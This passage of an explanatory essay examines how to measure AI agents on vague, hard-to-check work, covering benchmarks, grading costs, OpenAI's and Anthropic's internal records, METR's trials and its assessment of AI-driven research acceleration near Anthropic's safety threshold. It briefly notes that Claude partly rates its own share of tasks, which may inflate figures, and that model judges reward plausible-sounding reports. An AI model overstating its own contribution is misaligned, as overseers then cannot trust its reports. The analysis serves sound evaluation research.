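| Mindset | Independence, such as disagreeing with an instruction or dropping a dead end | 10 of 13 |
| Interaction | Good use of tools and sensible communication with people | 16 of 21 |
| Hands-on | Coding, setting up experiments and processing data | 8 of 14 |

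Wang and colleagues conclude that agents overlook details that are obvious to real researchers. The fabricated data are a good example, but the table does not suggest that agents are especially weak at judgement. The best system did worst on the practical tasks, though each category has so few tasks that the difference could be due to chance. Mini-SWE-Agent's lead over Claude Code with the same model is only five tasks, and much of that could also be due to chance.

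A 68.3% success rate doesn't mean that an agent can do 68.3% of an intern's work. The contributors deliberately picked problems that are hard for agents, and nearly all the tasks take less than ten minutes to evaluate, while real interns work on projects for months. The contributors also base their belief that the tasks are easy for people on their own experience. Timing a dozen new interns on the same tasks would test that belief.

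Wang and colleagues wanted repeatable results, so they graded with test scripts rather than language models. The scripts search for patterns in the agent's output, which they admit makes the grading less robust. For example, a script that searches for the word "fabricated" might fail a reviewer who wrote that the digits were "too uniform to be real measurements". Planted flaws also test only the mistakes that a designer thought of, and scoring code has the same limit with unstated constraints.

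### Freelance projects with a written brief

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that agents can improve quickly on work that only people can judge. It collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. An agent receives the client's brief and any input files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

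In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Chance typically moves a score on 240 projects by about 3 points, so both the rise over the year and Fable's lead are much too large to be noise.

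No program can check whether an animation is as good as a professional's, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. This is some evidence against the theory that agents improve mainly where code can check the answer. Training on well-defined, checkable tasks may teach skills that carry over to this work, or developers may have found other ways to train for it.

The index provides much less evidence about research or software engineering. Most of its projects are design and media work, such as product models, architectural drawings, video and audio. A few involve small games or data dashboards, and almost none could be called research.

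The projects also come with a brief that was good enough for a professional to finish the job, and Mazeika and colleagues left out types of work that require talking to the client. The agent still has to make choices of taste that the brief leaves open, and evaluators can accept many different results. But unlike the engineer in the export example, it doesn't have to find out what the client wants. The rise to 41.3% is therefore better evidence of how agents handle work that is hard to check than of how they handle vague goals.

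### Collecting tasks from daily work

A test of research and engineering needs tasks from those jobs, and the earlier proposal to collect fuzzy tasks from engineers' daily work includes a method for getting them:

1. Before starting a piece of work, the engineer saves a copy of the codebase and writes a short note of the broad intent.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. A language model expands the note into a specification that an agent could carry out, and drafts conditions for grading. A person checks that the conditions are sensible.
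4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. A language model grades the attempt against the conditions, or the engineer does.

An engineer who gets a complaint about slow exports might note down only "speed up exports for some customers". Two days later, the engineer knows that the problem is in the PDF report, what caused it, and why the quick patch failed. Grading an agent's attempt at the same task then takes fairly little effort, because the engineer only has to judge whether it could have replaced their own work.

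Tasks collected this way come from real work rather than only the part of it that is easy to score. Engineers also learn what current agents can do in their own jobs, which gives them a reason to take part.

In step 3, the agent receives the expanded specification, written after the engineer has worked out what the problem was. The task is still hard to check, but much of its vagueness is gone, as happened when the benchmark author rewrote the manager's complaint.

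With the saved note, a researcher could avoid this problem by giving one group of agents the original note and another the expanded specification, then having the engineer grade both groups' work. The experiments that remove information from instructions make a similar comparison, but they start from a complete task and make it artificially vague. The note was vague from the start and was written by someone who didn't yet know the answer. The engineer could also give credit for a sensible interpretation that differs from the one in the specification.

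Strategy documents and exploratory research would still be left out, because they are hard to grade even for the person who produced them. The proposal suggests testing the skills they require inside a larger project with a clearer goal. An agent that has to reach an ambitious research target must decide what to try first and how to spend its computing budget, and a poor choice will hurt the final result. Such projects are expensive to run, and the result doesn't show which decision caused a failure.

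### What a grade may cost

Human grading is affordable only if each grade is quick. The proposal suggests, as a rough target, that the total cost of grading a task over its lifetime should be about the same as the cost of its human baseline. If a task takes a person *T* hours, each grade takes a fraction *g* of that time, and agents make *n* attempts, then

$$n \times g \times T \le T \quad\text{so}\quad n \le \frac{1}{g}$$

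If each grade takes 5% of the time needed to do the task, 20 grades take as long as the task itself. That number is the same for tasks of any length, but each grade takes longer on a longer task. One grade would take 24 minutes on an eight-hour task and two hours on a 40-hour task.

METR normally runs each agent six times per task, so 20 grades would cover three models on one task. With one run per model, they would cover 20 models, but each result would depend more on luck, and a designer would need more tasks to compensate.

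The 5% figure is plausible for someone who has just done the work, but much too low for PaperBench. There, a paper takes 48 hours of human work and an attempt takes 20 hours to grade, so *g* is about 42% and the rule allows two grades. The engineer's advantage also shrinks over time, because new models appear every few months and by the twentieth attempt the engineer may have forgotten the details or left the company.

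Grading gets slower as agents improve, because clear failures take little time to grade and borderline work takes the most. Suppose that grading a clear failure takes 2% of the task's time and grading a borderline attempt takes 10%. If 80% of attempts are clear failures and the rest are borderline, the average is 3.6%, and a grading budget equal to the task's time covers 27 attempts. If only 20% are clear failures, the average rises to 8.4% and the same budget covers 11.

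The rule is most useful as a warning about long tasks. Grading 20 attempts at a month-long project would take an expert another month of work, and a single engineer can't do that alongside a job.

### When judges disagree or make mistakes

Experts who judge open-ended work often disagree, though not always about anything important. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, four people rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. Their ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The rater who thought it strongest also thought it less central than two of the others did. The raters mostly disagreed about whether to mark the critique down for strength or for centrality. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise multiplying strength by centrality instead of using either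 alone, which gives products between 0.21 and 0.34 here.

When overall ratings differ widely, the experts discuss the item, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a new rating alongside the original. Keeping the original matters because discussion can correct an error but sometimes lets the most confident person's view prevail.

Judges' mistakes distort low and high scores most. Let *p* be the share of an agent's work that is really good, *a* the chance that a judge accepts good work, and *b* the chance that a judge accepts bad work. The measured score is

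$$q = a\,p + b\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad work, so that *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. An agent whose work is good 10% of the time then scores 18%, and one whose work is good 90% of the time scores 82%. The weaker agent's score is nearly double its true rate, and the gap between the two agents shrinks from 80 points to 64.

The same formula limits how often the Remote Labor Index's evaluators could have accepted bad work. In 2025, they accepted only 2.5% of the best agent's work, so they can't have accepted much more than one in 40 of its bad results. They may accept bad work more often in 2026, because newer agents' failures probably look more professional.

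A majority vote helps if the judges make independent mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict about 90% of the time. But they cost three times as much as one judge, which would reduce the 20 attempts in the rule above to six. A vote also can't remove a preference that all the judges share. METR's staff may all favour the kind of evaluation METR already builds, and so all reject a good design of another kind. Maintainers who review code for a single project have the same problem.

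Language models can grade thousands of attempts cheaply, but METR's result on philosophical arguments is a reason for caution. Models were worse than people at rating critiques, which is much the same job as rating an agent's research report. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia is typical of the failures that Cooper and colleagues saw. The model restated the critique approvingly and accepted its conclusion with little scrutiny. A judge with this flaw would reward reports that sound right, which agents are good at writing.

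Detailed rubrics like PaperBench's reduce the problem by replacing one large judgement with many small ones, though experts still have to decide what the rubrics should include. Wang and colleagues plan a successor to AARRI-Bench with more open-ended questions and intend to use models for some of the judging.

Cooper manually checked the cases where human ratings differed most from those of the strongest model judges. This catches human slips, but it can also pull the human ratings towards the models', which would make the models look better at the test than they are. A safer check is to have experts grade a random sample of attempts without seeing the model's verdict. If the model judge rejects 60% of attempts as clear failures and experts grade only the rest, they grade 60% fewer attempts but save less than half the time, because the remaining attempts take longer to grade.

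## Records and trials of agents in actual work

AI companies have a large supply of real tasks, because their own researchers and engineers delegate work to agents every day and the systems record it. They wrote these requests to get something done, so nobody reworded them to suit a scoring program. METR has also timed software developers on their usual work and spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic.

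### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers agents' work for the company's own research staff. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed a task without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

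Success also depended heavily on the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

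The task lengths are estimates, since nobody timed people on the same tasks. OpenAI had explained its basic method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI used the estimated human time to measure difficulty. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two reports' success rates may not be comparable.

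If the updated method still drops uncertain outcomes, its success rate could be well off. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks uncertain, and 46% of the other 70 succeeded. There are then about 32 known successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample, because it is easier to tell from a record whether a program ran than whether an analysis was sound. Records of real work can therefore leave out hard-to-check tasks, much as benchmarks do.

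Counting only unaided successes also makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a correction or information that any colleague would have needed. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to speed up the export, then add ten minutes later that the customers meant the PDF report. A record that counts this message as help has the same flaw as AM-Bench, where an agent that asked a sensible question failed the task.

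### Better agents or better choices

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. A shift towards easier work could have a large effect. If a laboratory delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and agents always succeeded at 79% of the first and 25% of the second, increasing monitoring from one task in ten to four in ten would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

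Some of this probably happened. In its September report, OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this effect, though one three-hour task can still be much harder than another.

OpenAI could adjust for the change by calculating what October's success rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. In the imaginary laboratory, the adjusted rate would show no improvement. But the adjustment corrects only for differences that the categories capture, so it would miss a researcher who has learned to write clearer requests, or who has stopped asking agents to do the kind of debugging they always get wrong.

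Even without an adjustment, real improvement seems likely to explain much of the rise. Success at least roughly doubled in both length groups within seven months, and newer models did much better on fixed sets of tasks, where nobody could change what the agents received. The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction.

### Why some delegated work goes better

The gap between monitoring and serving code is large, but the two percentages may not be comparable. Most checks of a training run may find nothing wrong. If 70% of the runs had no problem, an agent that always reported no problem would be right 70% of the time. Interpreting the 79% requires knowing how often there was a problem and how often the agents missed it.

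*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the case when it describes agents as stumbling on core software engineering and failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference and serving code is specialised and often has to be extremely fast and work on thousands of processors, so the result is weak evidence about coding in general. The 75% also includes tasks on which the agent needed one correction, even if the researcher ended up using its code.

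Missing context may be less of a problem inside OpenAI than the experiments with shortened instructions suggest. OpenAI employees reported that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, which no outside engineer would know. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also declined, and the requests for help apparently did not move to another channel staffed by people.

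This is indirect evidence, because fewer questions could also mean the infrastructure improved. Still, it fits the earlier finding that agents cope much better when they can look up a fact. An agent with access to a company's code and logs can recover much of what the staff know, if somebody wrote it down.

OpenAI's agents seem to play little part in settling unclear goals. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a few sentences while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it announced in September that it had built an "automated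 research intern", it defined this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### What the researchers think of the output

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff complained of the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

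The same staff use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months.

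Spending and running time measure effort rather than results, and respondents give up nothing when they answer a question about a hypothetical trade. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Most of these problems also apply to OpenAI's survey. People's complaints may be more reliable because they describe faults people have seen in their own work, though interviews can't show how common those faults are.

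### The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

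Anthropic's figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI starts from tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic starts from all of its research work. If a company delegated 30% of its work and agents succeeded on half of that, they would complete only 15% of the total. Anthropic also allows for supervision that would disqualify a task from OpenAI's count.

Anthropic's definition is useful for studying ambiguity because it requires a broad prompt. Under this definition, an agent that needs a page of exact instructions hasn't led the task, even if it finishes without help. The weakness is that Claude partly grades itself. If it overestimates how much of a task it did or how broad the prompt was, the 26% will be too high, and if newer versions overestimate more, the trend will be inflated too.

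Anthropic also gives an example of such supervision. Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. It asked only about the step that could affect other people's work, as a careful employee probably would have.

### A trial with developers in early 2025

None of these records shows how long the work would have taken without AI. METR measured this in a randomised trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer when they could.

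The participants didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People who had just done the work were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is the best reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's.

The measured slowdown is out of date, since the models are from early 2025. The participants were also among the people AI was least likely to help. A developer who already knows where the bug is gains little from an assistant that has to search for it. The same tools might have sped up someone new to the project.

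In a trial like this, unlike in a benchmark, the developer works out what a real issue means and decides when the result is good enough, with or without AI. Time spent explaining the task to the model and correcting its output counts towards the total time. This makes the trial realistic, but it measures the developer and the AI together, so it can't show whether an agent would have understood the issue on its own.

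### Why the trial became hard to repeat

By February 2026, the result had reversed, and METR reported that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. But it also concluded that the trial's design could no longer measure the effect reliably. The true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

The main problem was that developers who expected a large benefit from AI didn't want to risk working without it. Some refused to take part, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of those five, the remaining six tasks show an average saving of only 8%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

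Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time for a single task misleading. For example, a task might take one hour by hand and two hours with an agent. Measured per task, AI would double the time, but a developer supervising three agents at once would complete three tasks in two hours, compared with two by hand.

One solution is to measure a developer's output over a week or a month instead of timing each task, but then somebody has to decide how much each piece of work is worth. METR's later study of a fixed research task avoids the selection problem because every participant gets the same task, but the task isn't part of their own work. METR has also explored automated analysis of agents' records, which would avoid asking anyone to work without AI but would again rely on uncertain task lengths, as OpenAI's figures do.

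### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Individual tasks are so hard to compare that METR tried to measure the progress of a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the development of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

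METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

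Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once recent internal models were added. Outsiders who saw only public releases could reasonably have thought that the pace of progress had hardly changed.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. The guess is very uncertain because there is no comparison case with the same staff and computing power but no agents, and because METR thinks other factors contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025.

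### How much of the evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and a table lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

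Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the recent acceleration to AI are redacted from the assessment. Readers can therefore judge the acceleration in benchmark scores much better than its cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but the redacted evidence can still leave a lot of doubt. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

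At least one public document sounded more definite than its private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a speedup above twofold as plausible. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

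The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment studies a real research organisation, where goals can be vague and ideas get abandoned, but it measures the result mainly with benchmarks of well-specified tasks. If agents had made Anthropic much faster at producing training data for tasks that code can check, AECI would rise quickly even if research on less clearly defined problems had barely sped up. The doubling is therefore good evidence that AI helps with some part of real research, but much weaker evidence that it helps equally with every part.

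### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work more than twofold, because that work is only one input to progress. Cotra estimates that speedup in three steps.

Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Let *s* be the growth rate of progress from methods and *c* the growth rate of training compute, so that the total rate is *s* + *c*. If the total becomes *a* times as fast while *c* stays the same, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

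$$m = a + (a - 1)\frac{c}{s}$$

For a doubling (*a* = 2), *m* is 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as methods were improving, and 3 if both had been advancing at the same rate. Cotra gives a similar range, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Without extra compute, speeding up progress by a factor of *m* takes *m*² times as much work, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much work.

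New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore puts the present figure at perhaps 10 and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The agreement between 10 and 12 does little to confirm either number. Squaring magnifies any error in the first estimate. With METR's plausible extremes of 1.3 and 3 in place of 2, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2 to 25, even before allowing for harder ideas. The staff's figure is a self-report, and the developers in METR's 2025 study were wrong about their own speed. Staff could also underestimate a real tenfold gain.

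Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, starts from the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In every economic model Kwa considered, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but the increase is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

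The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good, and does as much, as before. In METR's 2025 study of open-source projects, reviewers found agents' code long-winded. If agents now use twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold increase amounts to a fourfold one. Kwa's conclusion may still hold, but showing that would require redoing the calculation with the lower number.

### Help with work that agents can't finish

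An agent that fails more than half of its tasks can still save a researcher time, and one that succeeds fairly often can waste it. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes *k* hours. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person starts again from scratch after a failure, the expected time is

$$k + (1 - p)\,T$$

At OpenAI's 46% success rate, a task that takes three hours by hand would take an expected 2.1 hours with the agent if instructions and checking take half an hour, a saving of 29%. If they take two hours, the expected time rises to 3.6 hours, 21% longer than working by hand. Delegation saves time only if the success rate, *p*, is greater than *k*/*T*, where *k* is the time spent on instructions and checking and *T* is the time the task takes by hand. At the 25% success rate for serving code, instructing the agent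 and checking its work must take less than a quarter of the time needed to write the code by hand.

Failed attempts are often partly useful. If a failure still leaves half the work done, the expected time in the first case falls to 1.3 hours. The researcher may also work on something else while the agent runs. These effects could explain why staff who complain about slop still use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

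Vague and hard-to-check tasks tend to have a lower *p* and a higher *k*. A clear request takes a minute to write, and a test suite can check the result. For an open question, the researcher may have to explain the history of a project and then read the whole analysis for subtle mistakes. OpenAI had some of this trouble with mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that the company released a large set of AI-generated results in October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had also released formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check, but most research can't be checked this way.

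### Where the ambiguity goes in each design

The slow-export complaint would look different in each of these studies. In OpenAI's records, the task begins when the engineer writes to an agent. By then, the engineer may have phoned the customers and learned that the PDF report is at fault, which makes the request fairly clear. If the engineer thinks the complaint is too vague for an agent, it never appears in the records. Records therefore contain real ambiguity, but only as much as people choose to pass on to an agent.

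A randomised trial would measure whether AI made the whole job faster, including the phone calls, because timing starts with the complaint. But it would take months to run, and the models could be out of date before the results appeared. A study of the whole company would include the manager's decision that the export was worth fixing, but the export would be one small part of a total that depends on hiring, hardware and hundreds of other projects.

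A company could combine some of these advantages by saving the starting files and original request for a random sample of delegated tasks, then running each new model on the same sample. The requests would be real, and changes in what people delegate couldn't affect the trend. The researchers' later messages would be harder to reproduce, because a new agent might ask different questions and somebody who remembered the project would have to answer them. To include the tasks that people now keep for themselves, the company would have to sample from all of its work and give agents some tasks that nobody expects them to complete.

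## What the gap does to estimates and forecasts

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. Taken at face value, these results differ by a factor of about twelve, which at that doubling rate would delay a forecast by a little over a year. Much of the gap could come from differences in what METR and OpenAI counted, and the evidence that the gap is growing is weak.

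### A rough conversion

METR's time-horizon curve can turn OpenAI's success rates into a time horizon. The calculation below is a rough one made for this comparison, and neither OpenAI nor METR has endorsed it.

1. Give each of OpenAI's two bands a single length. The midpoint on a doubling scale is 2.83 hours for the two- to four-hour band and 5.66 hours for the four- to eight-hour band, exactly one doubling apart.
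2. Turn each success rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On METR's curve, log-odds fall by the same amount, *b*, with every doubling of task length.
3. Follow the line to log-odds of zero, which is a 50% success rate.

| | Success at 2.83 hours | Success at 5.66 hours | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% (log-odds −1.21) | 13% (−1.90) | 0.69 |
| October 2026 | 46% (−0.16) | 35% (−0.62) | 0.46 |

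The horizons are then

$$h_{\text{March}} = 2.83 \times 2^{-1.21/0.69} \approx 0.8 \text{ hours}$$

$$h_{\text{October}} = 2.83 \times 2^{-0.16/0.46} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

METR's figure of 27 hours is about twelve times the October figure of 2.2 hours. The increase from 0.8 to 2.2 hours in seven months is 1.4 doublings, or one every five months.

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so this calculation can't reveal a bad fit. The March horizon is also an extrapolation, because it is well below the shortest task in either band.

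### Why the two figures are not like for like

The difference that could matter most is whose working time defines a task's length. METR uses the time taken by skilled people who have never seen the project. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for work inside its own systems. If that person is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the same job would count as much shorter than it would under METR's method.

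Kwa and colleagues have the only direct measurement of this, from five issues in METR's own code that took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Agents' success rates on those issues were compatible with their benchmark horizons when METR used the contractors' times as the task lengths, but not when it used the maintainers' times. With the same 5- to 18-fold difference, a job that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take an outsider 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours.

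So a difference between two kinds of worker could in principle explain the whole twelvefold gap. Five issues from one organisation can't establish that it does, and OpenAI's estimates may not reflect how long an insider would take. But the comparison shows that the factor of twelve alone is weak evidence about agents.

The insider's advantage may also depend on the length of the task. Suppose an insider fixes a bug in one hour and an outsider takes ten, because the outsider spends nine hours learning the codebase. If the outsider needs the same nine hours for a longer task, a job that takes the insider 40 hours takes the outsider 49, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.2. The gap between the two kinds of horizon would then shrink as agents take on longer tasks. If the insider's advantage is instead a sense of which approaches will fail, it could be just as large on a long project. Nobody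 has measured which explanation is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's figures count only unaided successes, whereas METR's agents start with everything they need. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved some human intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% unaided success rate would mean that at least 70% of these tasks succeeded when aided successes are included. Using October's slope for success rate against task length, a 70% rate would put the horizon at about 20 hours. This estimate is too generous because the person may have done the hardest part in some cases, and the September and October reports also used different methods. Still, counting aided successes could by itself move OpenAI's result most of the way to METR's.

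A person completed each of METR's original tasks at least once before METR used it. Nobody does this for requests in a research company, and some must be impossible because data are missing, the agent lacks a permission, or the bug is in somebody else's hardware. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks in October would rise to 57.5% on the feasible ones, and their horizon on feasible tasks would be 4.1 hours. That would cut the gap from twelvefold to between six- and sevenfold.

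METR's 27 hours is the top result among the public models it tested, while OpenAI's rate is an average over whichever agents its staff used in October. If those agents were on average one doubling behind the best model on METR's list, the difference in models accounts for half of the gap.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and it's hard to say whether this raises or lowers agents' overall success rate. They keep back tasks they think are hopeless, which raises it. But trying an agent takes little effort, so they may also delegate long shots that no benchmark designer would include, which would lower it.

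Multiplied together, an insider advantage of five, a model lag of two and a small allowance for impossible tasks already come to about twelve, even if vague goals and hard-to-check results contribute nothing. Other differences could make the measured gap too small. For instance, if OpenAI's classifier still drops uncertain outcomes, the true success rate may be lower than 46%. The factor of twelve is therefore a poor measure of how much ambiguity reduces an agent's success. It is more useful as a rough correction for estimating unaided success on the tasks that one company delegates from METR's chart.

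### From a gap to a delay

If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor *G*, and both horizons double every *D* months, real work reaches any given level later by

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 G$$

With a doubling time *D* of 3.6 months and a gap *G* of 12, which is about 3.6 doublings, the delay is about 13 months. Kwa and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2025 to argue that their main forecast would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. Faster progress strengthens this argument because it shortens the delay. At the seven-month doubling time they found then, a twelvefold gap would have meant a delay of 25 months.

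The picture changes if the real-world horizon doubles more slowly. Take a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues use as a milestone, and suppose that present trends simply continue:

| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 | Around September 2027 |
| Delegated work, constant gap | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | 22 | Late 2028 |
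| Delegated work, slower trend | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 31 | Mid-2029 |

In the last row, the delay relative to METR's tasks is 22 months rather than 13, and each further doubling adds 1.4 months. The gap would be about 23-fold a year from now.

(In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. METR's measured trend has since sped up so much that even the version with a twelvefold handicap arrives at the early end of that range.)

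A forecaster can tolerate considerable uncertainty about the level of performance on real work if its trend is parallel to the benchmark trend. An error in the trend matters more the further ahead the forecast extends.

### Naam's case for a growing gap

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trends are not parallel. Naam compares figures on delegated work from OpenAI and Google with two kinds of projection. One is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The other uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index behind Anthropic's AECI, to estimate the horizon METR would have measured.

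Naam uses 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the ECI-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114, respectively. For the best models as of 1 September, the ECI method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's.

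Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either projection implied, and concludes that the gap is widening. Naam blames the practice of choosing benchmark tasks that are easy to score, and credits METR with working on the problem.

The post answers the objections that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and that some real tasks are impossible.

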